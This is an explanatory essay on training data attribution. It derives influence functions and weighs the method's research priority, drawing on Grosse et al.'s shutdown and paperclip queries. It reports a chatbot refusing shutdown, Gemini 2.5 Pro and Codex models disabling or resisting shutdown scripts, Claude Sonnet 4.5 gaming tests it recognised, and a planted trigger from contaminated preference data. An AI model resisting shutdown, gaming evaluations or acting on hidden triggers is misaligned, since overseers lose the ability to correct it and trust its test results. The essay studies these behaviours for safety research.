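# Training Data Attribution: Is It Tractable, and How Much Priority Should It Have in Interpretability Research?

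## What training data attribution measures

Training data attribution (attribution, for short) is a branch of machine learning research that tries to find out which training examples caused a trained model to behave as it does. The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which contain very long lists of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the network predicts text well. A loss function measures how well it predicts by giving each training example a penalty, which is high when the model assigns the example's text a low probability. Training looks for parameters that make the average penalty small. The model's later behavior depends on those parameters, which depend in large part on the data, so attribution tries to trace the behavior back through the parameters to the training examples.

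The idea is older than deep learning. Statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s studied whether one odd observation was pulling a regression line towards it. Their datasets were tiny; one classic analysis had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the statisticians' method to neural networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a version of it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

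One of their test cases was a dialogue in which a chatbot declines to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the training passage with the highest estimated influence on that reply was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only had words such as "continue" and "existing" in common with the reply. What does it mean to say that the Hal scene influenced the reply?

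### The counterfactual question

Training data attribution usually measures how a model's output would differ if particular examples had not been in its training data.

Making that precise takes a few terms. The query is the output or behaviour whose causes the researcher wants to find. The researcher then picks a measured quantity, a single number that stands for the query and that anyone can compute from the model's parameters. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report on the method's uses, list the common choices: the loss on the query text, its log probability, or the raw scores (logits) from which the model derives its probabilities. The counterfactual effect of an example is the difference in the measured quantity between the model as trained and the model that would have resulted without the example. If f is the measured quantity, θ the actual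 parameters and θ₋z the parameters after training without example z, the effect of removing z is

f(θ₋z) − f(θ).

The choice of f matters because different measures of the same behavior can have different causes in the training data. For example, f could be the probability of the exact shutdown reply, or the probability that the reply refuses consent in any wording.

The sign of an attribution score often causes confusion because a helpful example raises the probability of the query but lowers its loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, a 2020 paper on language-processing models, uses the convention that most readers find natural, in which a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Many papers call such examples proponents and those with the opposite effect opponents.

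Researchers must also choose what to remove. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) lists units ranging from single tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to whole documents, groups of documents and entire domains. The usual unit is a single example, but this is often the wrong choice for language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) points out that dozens of differently worded articles may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. The model still learns the fact if any one of them is removed, so each article has a counterfactual effect close to zero, even though the model might not learn the fact if all of them were removed. A list of single-document effects would then suggest that no document taught the model the fact. For this reason, some researchers prefer group attribution, which measures the effect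 of removing a topic, a source or some other set as a whole.

A developer might also change the training data in ways other than removing documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing the whole mixture of sources, and warns that an estimate for one of these actions does not support conclusions about another. The same caution applies when using a document's past effect to predict its future effect, because a model may gain nothing from training again on a document that taught it something essential.

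### Retraining

The direct way to find an example's counterfactual effect is to delete the example, train the model again from the start, and compare the two models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this procedure, called leave-one-out retraining, to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg. A layperson can understand it, it works for any kind of model, and it needs no assumption about how the model learns.

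Leave-one-out retraining also needs n + 1 training runs to cover n examples. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues estimated that a frontier language model's training set contains around 100 billion sequences. Covering all of them would take about 100 billion training runs, which no developer could afford.

Even that figure is too low, because training involves chance. The starting parameters and the order of the data vary, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. The effect of one document among billions is easily smaller than this noise. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs. The sensible target is therefore the average effect over many possible runs, which differs slightly from what a developer wants to know about the one model it has released.

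Retraining-based methods apply the same principle with fewer training runs. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang proposed training a limited number of models, each on a random subset of about 70% of the data. An example's score is the average query loss of the models trained without it minus the average for the models trained with it, so every run gives information about every example. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) went further and fitted a function that takes any subset of the training set and predicts the output of a model trained on it. A linear function with one weight per example predicted well.

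These methods are the most closely tied to the counterfactual because they observe it. But they take a lot of compute, and Cheng and colleagues report that datamodels required training over 100,000 networks. That rules these methods out for large language models, so researchers mainly use them on small models, to get correct answers for checking estimates that take less compute.

### Similarity

Similarity-based methods look for training examples that resemble the query, without estimating the counterfactual. Some compare the words, using the same formulas as search engines. Others run both texts through a network and compare the activations (the numbers the network computes between its input and output). Either way, the method returns the training example that scores highest on some measure of relevance, as *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) describes. These methods take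 little compute because they need no retraining or gradients.

Similarity to the query doesn't show that a training example mattered. A close match may be redundant, like any one of the Curie articles, and a dissimilar example may have influenced the output. Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a dog-versus-fish classifier recognise one picture of a fish were pictures of dogs. Cheng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which representation similarity picked images that looked more like the query than those picked by datamodels, but was worse at predicting the results of removing data.

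Similarity is still useful to someone who wants to check whether an answer is true, because they need documents that support it, whether or not the model learned from them. Matlin and colleagues call this task corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which concerns how the data shaped the model. The two can give very different results. In one study they cite, the examples that most influenced a factual answer often did not state the fact.

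### Gradients

Gradient-based methods try to compute the counterfactual effect without building the second model. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a quantity changes as the parameters change. These methods take the gradient of the loss on a training example and the gradient of the loss on the query, both at the trained parameters. If a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example would also lower the loss on the query, the example probably helped the model with the query.

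The simplest methods in this family only multiply the two gradients together. TracIn does this at several points saved during training and adds up the results, which tracks how much each example contributed to reducing the query's loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd do not count TracIn as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, and Cheng and colleagues find that it lacks a connection to the counterfactual.

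Under certain assumptions, influence functions estimate the counterfactual effect from gradients and curvature at the end of training. Unrolled differentiation is more faithful but more computationally demanding. It follows the effect of slightly down-weighting an example through every step of the training run, so, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, it does not depend on the model having converged. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced a compromise, SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one.

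Most of the argument over attribution for language models concerns influence functions, so the formula is worth deriving in full.

### The influence function, step by step

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z at parameters θ, let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that make R as small as possible. Koh and Liang start by giving one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

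R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of the example, while −1/n cancels the existing copy, which amounts to deleting it. The task is to find Δ, the movement of the optimum as ε changes.

At any smooth minimum the gradient is zero. The new optimum, θ̂ + Δ, must therefore satisfy

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

If Δ is small, each gradient at the new point is roughly its value at the old point plus the curvature times Δ. The curvature of the average loss is the Hessian, H, the matrix of its second derivatives. One term drops out at once: ∇R(θ̂) is zero, because θ̂ was the old minimum. What remains is

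H Δ + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.

The middle term is the product of two small quantities, ε and Δ, so the derivation discards it. Solving for Δ gives the influence of the example on the parameters:

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is minus the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient, scaled by the extra weight. The last step carries the movement over to the query. A small change in the parameters changes f by the query's gradient times that change, so removing the example, with ε = −1/n, gives

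f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The example's gradient gives the strength and direction of its pull on the parameters. The query's gradient measures how much moving the parameters in that direction would affect the model's behavior on the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data, which limits how far the pull moves the parameters. The same pull moves them much less in directions that the rest of the data tightly constrains, where curvature is high, than in directions it constrains only weakly.

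Koh and Liang tested what this middle factor contributes, using a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training image of a 7 was scored as helpful for recognising a 7, although many were harmful. The full formula identified the harmful images.

The formula also doesn't require retraining any model. For a given query, one can multiply the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient in turn. But the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion times a billion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it, and they often compress the gradients as well.

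### What the formula assumes

Three assumptions went into the derivation, and each has its own place in it.

There must be a single best setting of the parameters. If many settings fit the data equally well, the loss is flat in some directions, H has no inverse, and there is no unique new optimum. Koh and Liang ensure a single optimum by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point.

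Training must also have reached that optimum, or ∇R(θ̂) would not be zero. The change must be small too, because the derivation uses linear approximations near θ̂ and drops a product of small terms.

All of this can hold for simple models. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression (a standard convex classifier) to 55,000 images of digits, deleted influential examples one at a time, retrained, and found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones. Large neural networks meet neither of the conditions on the optimum, because many settings of their parameters fit about equally well and developers stop training early. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives uncertain convergence as one reason for the poor results it reports.

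Without a single optimum, the counterfactual becomes ambiguous. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe retraining after a deletion either from a new random start or from the parameters already reached. Both methods reach the same solution when the loss is smooth and convex, but they may reach different ones for a neural network. The original question, how the output would differ if the examples had never been in the training data, is about retraining from a new start, whereas an influence function more closely approximates retraining from the existing parameters.

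### A worked example

The smallest useful model has one parameter, θ, which we fit here to three training values, 1, 2 and 6. The loss on each value z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)², so the best θ is the mean, 3. The loss is quadratic with a single minimum, and the fit has reached it, so any error in the formula's prediction must come from the size of the change.

We now remove the 6, whose gradient at θ = 3 is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that the estimate changes by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The true answer is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

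For n values, the formula predicts a movement of (θ̂ − z)/n, while the exact movement is (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1). The exact movement is larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is one and a half for three values and about 1.001 for a thousand. The error comes entirely from the discarded middle term, and with that term restored, the equation gives exactly 1.5. In this model, the error for one example approaches zero as n grows.

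The formula's error does not always vanish for groups. Removing m of the n values at once moves the result by n/(n − m) times the predicted amount, so deleting half of the dataset moves it twice as far as predicted, however large the dataset is. The same arithmetic shows why a group can have a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects, a pattern that Hammoudeh and Lowd report for related examples in general.

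Suppose the query is a new value, 4, and the measured quantity is the loss on it, which is 0.5 when θ is 3.

| Value removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate | Predicted change in query loss | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.00 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.50 | −0.33 | −0.375 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | +1.00 | +2.625 |

The 6 is a proponent of the query because the model fits the new value worse without it. The 1 and the 2 are opponents. The formula gets every sign right and ranks the three values correctly, but it badly misestimates the size of the largest effect, because the query's loss is also curved and the formula treats it as a straight line. It even predicts that removing the 1 would push the query's loss below zero, which is impossible. Errors like these are acceptable to someone who only wants to know which twenty documents to read first, but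 not to someone who wants to know how much less often a model would misbehave after a deletion.

### Data as cause, internals as cause

Training data attribution is one of several ways to explain a model's behaviour. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for Quanda, a software library for attribution, describes it as following work on which parts of an input drove a prediction. The page places it alongside mechanistic interpretability, which explains behaviour by the model's internal activations and weights.

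Mechanistic interpretability and attribution both look for causes, but they vary different things. A mechanistic researcher takes the trained model as given, asks which internal parts produced the output, and would naturally test this by switching off or altering a part and running the model again. Attribution asks how the model came to have those parts, so the natural test is to change the data and retrain. Cheng and colleagues call attribution a "sister branch" of mechanistic interpretability, with training data in place of weights.

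Grosse and colleagues distinguish attribution from reverse-engineering circuits by where each starts. Reverse-engineering works from the bottom up, and it is hard to connect small mechanisms to the behaviour of a model with billions of parameters. Researchers using attribution start with a behaviour they care about and look for evidence that separates rival explanations. For example, the shutdown reply could be a near copy of some text in the training set, an imitation of fictional machines, or the product of something like planning. A sample of the model's output fits all three explanations, but a list of influential passages might rule out at least one.

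Koh and Liang showed that inspecting a model's parameters and tracing its errors to training data can give different results. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after altering the data so that it included only four children, three of whom were readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The parameter for the feature that marks a patient as a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But when they computed influence scores for one of the errors, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. This is a neat demonstration but weak evidence about today's methods, because Koh and Liang planted the fault, the model was a logistic regression, and reading coefficients is a much cruder form of inspection than anything mechanistic interpretability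 researchers now do.

Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same behaviour. A circuit may implement a refusal, for example, and a set of documents may have caused that circuit to form. To change the behaviour, a developer could use the first explanation to edit the model, or the second to change the data and train again.

### Which training data?

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, uses general text. Post-training covers all the later, much smaller stages, which use chosen examples and human preferences to shape how the model behaves.

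The distinction limits what an attribution result can show. The chatbot in the shutdown dialogue had been post-trained, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence only on the pre-trained model, which they list as a limitation. Their result is evidence about where the material for such a reply may have come from, but not about whether post-training made the reply more or less likely.

Attribution is also easier for fine-tuning than for pre-training. Cheng and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning sets (the data for further training of a finished base model) contain millions or low billions of examples, against roughly 100 billion for pre-training, so gradient methods need far less compute and actual retraining may be feasible. Attribution across both stages is harder than for either alone. The influence function assumes one loss and one optimum, and it cannot show whether removing an example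 early in training would have a different effect from removing it late. Methods that follow the training run, such as SOURCE, are better suited to that.

### Three tests of priority

Whether attribution deserves more researchers and money is a separate question from how it works. Effective altruists commonly judge causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and these criteria suit research methods just as well.

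Importance is how much success would help. For attribution as a safety tool, success means finding and fixing dangerous behaviour that would otherwise go unexplained, so a result that a keyword search could have found adds little. Better attribution may also help developers build more capable models, which Cheng and colleagues count as a possible harm.

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort produces. For training data attribution, it depends on accuracy and compute. These trade off against each other, because the methods that measure the counterfactual directly need too much compute to run on a large model.

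Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already gets. The first researchers tend to find the easy results, so another person adds more where few are working. Cheng and colleagues observed in 2024 that attribution had received much less coverage than mechanistic interpretability, and that several researchers they spoke to did not know of its recent advances. Low attention can mean that people overlooked an opportunity, or that they considered it and decided their time was better spent elsewhere.

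## The case for giving attribution more priority

Cheng and colleagues make the fullest argument for putting more effort into attribution, in a report written in mid-2024 for the Future of Life Foundation, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. One of the four authors, Juhan Bae, was also a lead author of the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, so the argument comes partly from inside the field.

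### A sister branch of mechanistic interpretability

Cheng and colleagues considered three ways attribution could affect large-scale risks, and only one favours giving it more priority. They expect the effects on society to be marginal. Attribution could make chatbots somewhat more accurate, for example, but it would not change the false information people get from recommendation algorithms and polarised news. They expect the effects on AI capabilities to be harmful, because a developer who knows which data helps most can train a smaller model on fewer examples, and faster progress in AI may bring more risk. They hope for benefits in technical safety, where they think attribution's impact is "perhaps comparable" to that of mechanistic interpretability.

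One argument for giving attribution more priority is that studying a model's training data parallels studying its weights. Safety researchers could use attribution to investigate whether a model draws heavily on text that displays deceptiveness or power-seeking. They could also use it to investigate whether the model computes the answers to maths problems or has memorised them.

The parallel shows that the two fields study related questions, but not that they are equally useful. Cheng and colleagues don't estimate how much either field would reduce risk. The comparison will persuade only people who already think highly of mechanistic interpretability.

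Their claims about tractability and neglectedness are more concrete. They argue that compressed gradients make attribution on the largest models affordable for a large AI company, and they forecast that making it efficient and accurate would take two to five years. They also suspect that researchers and the leaders of AI companies underestimate how feasible it is, so publicity alone might attract funding. This suspicion rests mostly on conversations with researchers. It is also in tension with their expectation that companies will soon fund the work for their own reasons. If companies do, a researcher who joins the field to improve safety adds less.

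Cheng and colleagues say that there "isn't a conclusive answer" on whether attribution would reduce large-scale risks overall. Attribution may increase risk in the short to medium term by speeding up AI development, but they expect its benefits for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) to outweigh that harm in the long run. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years should give these benefits less weight, because they might come too late.

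### Removing a fault at its source

A more specific argument is that attribution would let developers remove the cause of a fault. When a model behaves badly, developers can train it further on examples of good behaviour or block the bad outputs with a filter. Either patch may work on the prompts the developers thought of and fail on others, because the model may still contain what it learned from the original data. If the developers knew which examples taught it the behaviour, they could delete those examples and train a new model that would never learn it.

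*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a language model that learned an undesirable behaviour from contaminated preference data (records of which answers a developer wants the model to favour). The behaviour appeared when a prompt contained a harmless-looking formatting instruction, so standard safety evaluations missed it. A developer who patched the model's response to that instruction would not know whether other triggers remained. Deleting the contaminated records should remove every trigger that came from them, including undiscovered ones.

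The paper states that when harmful behaviours emerge from post-training, "we lack tools to trace them to responsible datapoints", and calls this a safety gap. Its proposed tool ranks training examples by the model's activations and does not use influence functions, so the paper supports the goal of attribution more directly than it supports any gradient-based method.

Repair is most plausible for post-training, where a developer can afford to repeat the run. If the fault comes from pre-training, removing its source means repeating the largest stage of training, so the developer would probably patch the current model and correct the data for the next one. As with the Curie articles, deleting a few of the documents behind a fault may achieve nothing, and deleting all of them may remove knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

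### Finding out why a model misbehaved

Developers may need to know why a model learned to misbehave even if they don't plan to retrain it. J Rosser, an Oxford doctoral student who also works on interpretability and data attribution at Google DeepMind, wants to trace misbehaviour after post-training to its cause: "was it the data, the base model, or something else?" Rosser's project would start with a freshly post-trained model that shows a specific fault. It would use gradient-based attribution to identify the examples most responsible, and compare signals from the base model and the fine-tuning data to indicate where the behaviour came from. Rosser aims to automate the whole investigation.

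Attribution matters because the right remedy for a model's error depends on the cause. Suppose a model gives a false account of a massacre. If it learned the account from state propaganda, the developer could remove the propaganda. But if it made the account up because its training data contained almost nothing about the event, the developer would need to add documents. Cleaning the fine-tuning data would not remove a fault that was already in the base model.

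Attribution is especially attractive for investigating deception, because a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence about its aims. In his talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) pointed out that a model could be trying to persuade people that it has particular desires or lacks particular capabilities, and that nobody can rule this out from its outputs alone. Attribution uses the training data and the parameters, so it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Grosse also said that if language models ever started scheming against people, it would probably be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. He therefore thought understanding fine-tuning would be critical for preventing scheming, although his own results concerned pre-training.

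Investigators need to interpret the results carefully, because an attribution method ranks training examples whether or not the data was at fault. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from others. A company might do this to blame a dataset it bought instead of its own training objective. The paper concludes that a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of the data's influence, so an important investigation should probably use several families.

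### Why safety researchers took an interest

The AI company Anthropic raised the question behind these hopes before it had published any results. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, gives the example of a model that plays the role of a deceptive AI. The model could be harmlessly repeating near-identical training text, or the behaviour could have become part of its general conception of how AI assistants behave. The second possibility is more worrying because the behaviour would then carry over to new situations.

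Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published their answer that August. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, explains how to tell the possibilities apart. If a model splices together passages it has seen, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the response. If those passages share only a theme with the response, the model has probably learned something more abstract.

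The researchers compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most of their analysis they scanned at least 10 million training passages, each 512 tokens long, and estimated how much one extra copy of each passage would raise the probability of the response. The pattern from the shutdown query, with shared words in the smallest model and shared ideas in the largest, also appeared for other queries:

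| Query | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" over and over | An article about machines that might hide their abilities to protect themselves |
| A chatbot says its goal is to gain power and resources | Text about game servers that mentions defending yourself against hostile players | An article about a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee |
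| A chatbot rejects a deal to be slightly harmful in return for being more helpful | A comment on parody that contains the phrase "race to the bottom" | A passage on designing an AI agent's objectives to avoid damage |
| A word problem about selling clips | Unrelated text that contains the word "clips" | An explanation of the reasoning for a similar problem |

The largest model's patterns of influence also carried over between languages. The researchers translated the shutdown dialogue into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the ten English passages that had ranked highest for the original. These passages had essentially no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but Grosse reported that in the largest they had as much influence on the translations as on the original.

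The examples look more consistently relevant than the full results. Grosse and colleagues noticed that passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often seemed irrelevant, so they usually left them out of their illustrations. They did not know whether these were errors in the method or real influences. The paperclip article in the table ranked fourth. However, the researchers paid crowdworkers to read the unfiltered top few passages for seven queries, and the workers found most of the passages relevant.

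### Imitation or planning?

The role-playing results interested safety researchers most, because they bear on whether the shutdown reply came from imitation or planning. The more worrying possibility, according to *Influence functions*, a LessWrong post that explains the method, is that the model has learned that survival helps with almost any goal. Grosse acknowledged that the model in the dialogue could not prevent its shutdown. But he was concerned that a stated desire to survive could influence a model's actions much later in a chain of reasoning, because whatever a model writes affects what it does next.

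Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was probably imitating. The passages that influenced the largest model's shutdown reply were mostly science fiction about AIs with humanlike qualities. Those that influenced the paperclip plan and the wish for power were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI, many of which discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. None of the passages contained near-copies of the model's sentences, though the researchers' keyword search would probably have found any, so the model seemed to be imitating ideas rather than wording.

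A much simpler test supports this reading of the paperclip response. Grosse mentioned that the model doesn't give this kind of answer when the same question is about staplers instead. A general tendency to plan for power should produce similar answers about staplers. Changing one word in a prompt takes almost no compute, so this example is weak support for the claim that researchers needed attribution to reach the conclusion.

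The evidence against planning is weak, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledged. They found no training passages about complex plans near the top of the lists. But if the model had learned to plan from many examples, each would have a small influence, and none would rank near the top. They preferred imitation because it was the simpler explanation.

No single passage had much influence on any of these responses. On the researchers' scale, a score of 1 means that an extra copy of the passage multiplies the probability of the response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase of about 10%, were rare. The paperclip article scored 0.075, or about 8%. Influence was still concentrated in a small share of the passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This pattern makes the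 behaviour easier to explain than to repair. The lists show that the model has absorbed a genre of writing about AI, but deleting the Hal scene would probably leave the shutdown reply almost as likely as before.

### How the findings have held up

The best confirmation concerns an unexpected finding by Grosse and colleagues that training text only had a significant influence when its phrases came in the same order as in the query. To test this, they invented a sentence stating that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of different versions of it. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the office came before the name. When the name came first, the influence dropped, and deleting everything except the name did not lower it further, so the statement that Pfaff was president contributed nothing in that order.

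This was only a prediction about what training would do until Owain Evans and his collaborators ran the experiment. As Grosse described it, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and tested it in the other, and the model did no better than chance. The result became known as the reversal curse. It shows that influence functions can reveal something true and surprising about how language models learn, but not that they can pick out the right documents from millions of candidates, which repair and forensics require.

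The trend towards abstraction has weaker support. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain any language model to check it. They compared their estimates with a substitute for retraining that keeps the model close to its final parameters, and they did this for only one language model, which had 810 million parameters. They did not run this check on the largest model, where the abstract passages appeared. Li and colleagues later reported poor results for influence functions on language models, which is another reason for caution.

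In the comments on *Influence functions*, one reader asked why anyone should care about this substitute when the real question is what would happen after retraining without the example. The reply conceded that the method would miss data that triggered an abrupt change partway through training, but suggested that the scores might instead show what kind of information the model extracts from text like this. That would be enough for studying how models generalise, but a developer who wants to delete the cause of a fault needs to know what retraining without the example would do.

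### What has to be true

Part of the case for attribution follows from the definition of a counterfactual effect. If a model would not have misbehaved without certain examples, then training it without them prevents the misbehaviour. The rest of the case depends on empirical premises and on how to weigh safer models later against faster AI progress now, which is at least partly a value judgement.

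| Premise | Depends on | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked examples caused the behaviour | Accuracy | Deleting them, retraining and measuring the behaviour |
| A set small enough to delete caused most of it | The behaviour having a limited source | Repeating the deletion with larger and larger sets |
| Developers can afford the analysis on the model that misbehaved | Cost | Running it on a model of that size with its full training data |
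| Cheaper methods would not have found the same cause | Usefulness | Giving every method the same fault to trace |
| Another researcher would add more here than elsewhere | Neglectedness | Comparing the people and money in each field with their results |

Attribution could fail for repair but still be useful for forensics, or the reverse. A developer repairing a model needs a source small enough to remove, but can tolerate some false positives, because deleting a few hundred unrelated examples usually does little harm. An investigator can learn from a source that is too large to remove, as the science-fiction results suggest, but a false positive could lead to the wrong explanation. Attribution might also prove accurate and practical only for post-training. Rosser's project could then still succeed, but the source of behaviour that a model acquired in pre-training, such as the shutdown reply,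 would remain uncertain.

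## The case for putting other safety work first

A research method can work well and still deserve less priority than something else. Few people have argued this about attribution. Most of the arguments for putting other work first come from a wider debate about interpretability. One of these arguments has no well-known advocate in print, although it follows directly from how attribution works.

### Simple methods first

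Researchers who work on attribution have less time for other work, and supporters of pragmatic interpretability take this tradeoff especially seriously. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes their approach as tackling concrete safety problems with lightweight tools and testing the results, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The entry estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

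In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed by the progress. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). It then picks a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for that problem on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept in the activations), and steering (adding or subtracting a direction in the activations). The team develops more complicated methods only when these fail.

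In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems and learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

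Grosse and colleagues scanned millions of training passages to explain a chatbot's reply about shutdown, while the DeepMind team needed only a few prompts to find out what drove Gemini's behaviour in the situation they studied. The prompts did not show where Gemini learned to put finishing a task ahead of an instruction to stop, but a developer who only wants to know whether the model was scheming does not need that information.

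The second answer matters more when the simple fix fails. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues speculate that training on coding tasks may have made these models inclined to treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve. Attribution is a natural way to test this claim because it concerns the effect of training data, but only OpenAI has the data and the models.

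The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a more general warning. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many components, each of which should ideally stand for one concept. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed the activations, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better than ordinary probes, but on concrete tasks they mostly did not. The team then gave this work lower priority, although it still considers the tool useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

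Attribution researchers could make a similar mistake if they keep improving the match between their estimates and the results of retraining small models without ever solving a safety problem. Their measure is more meaningful than reconstruction accuracy, because a developer who plans to delete data wants to know what the deletion will do. But even a perfect score would not show that the developer needed attribution to fix the model.

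Pragmatic researchers have also found a way to prevent a fault without removing the training data that causes it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the DeepMind team, studied fine-tuning data in which every example contained the same misleading cue, so deleting the responsible examples would have meant deleting the whole dataset. During fine-tuning, they instead blocked the parts of the model's activations that represented the unwanted concept. The method can prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

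The DeepMind team still named attribution among the research areas it finds promising, both for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour and for learning from large datasets. It added that it would welcome simpler approaches to the same problems. On the pragmatic view, then, attribution has no special standing, but there is no reason to avoid it where simpler methods have failed. Some attribution methods are themselves fairly simple, such as ranking training examples with a probe.

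Critics of the pragmatic view think it undervalues basic science. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues accept that their approach might miss breakthroughs and want part of the field to keep doing basic science, but they think too many interpretability researchers already choose it because they find it the most appealing.

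The dispute matters less for attribution than it first appears, because Nanda and colleagues count a successful prediction as a proxy task as long as the phenomenon it helps explain matters for safety. Influence functions suggested the reversal curse, and an experiment then confirmed it. This comes close to meeting their standard, although the reversal curse concerns how models learn facts rather than dangerous behaviour.

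### Faults that nobody has seen

Another argument, which has no well-known advocate, is that attribution only helps with behaviour someone has already seen or suspected, because it starts with a query. The most dangerous fault may be one that nobody has seen. If a model conceals a goal until it has a chance to act on it, researchers have no output revealing that goal to trace back to the training data before then.

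Nanda and colleagues recount that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

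Before the researchers steered the model, there would have been no misbehaviour for attribution to explain. Afterwards, they could have asked which training data had taught the model to behave badly, or to recognise tests. But Nanda and colleagues point out that such a direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened here, but the same uncertainty would apply to an attribution study of the steered outputs.

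An investigator can partly get around the problem by writing the query. Influence functions can estimate what made any text more or less likely, including text the model never produced, like the invented sentence about the president of Astrobia. Someone who suspects a hidden goal could write a statement of it and search for training examples that make the model more likely to produce that statement. This still requires a good guess about the goal, and a model might pursue a goal that it is unlikely to state.

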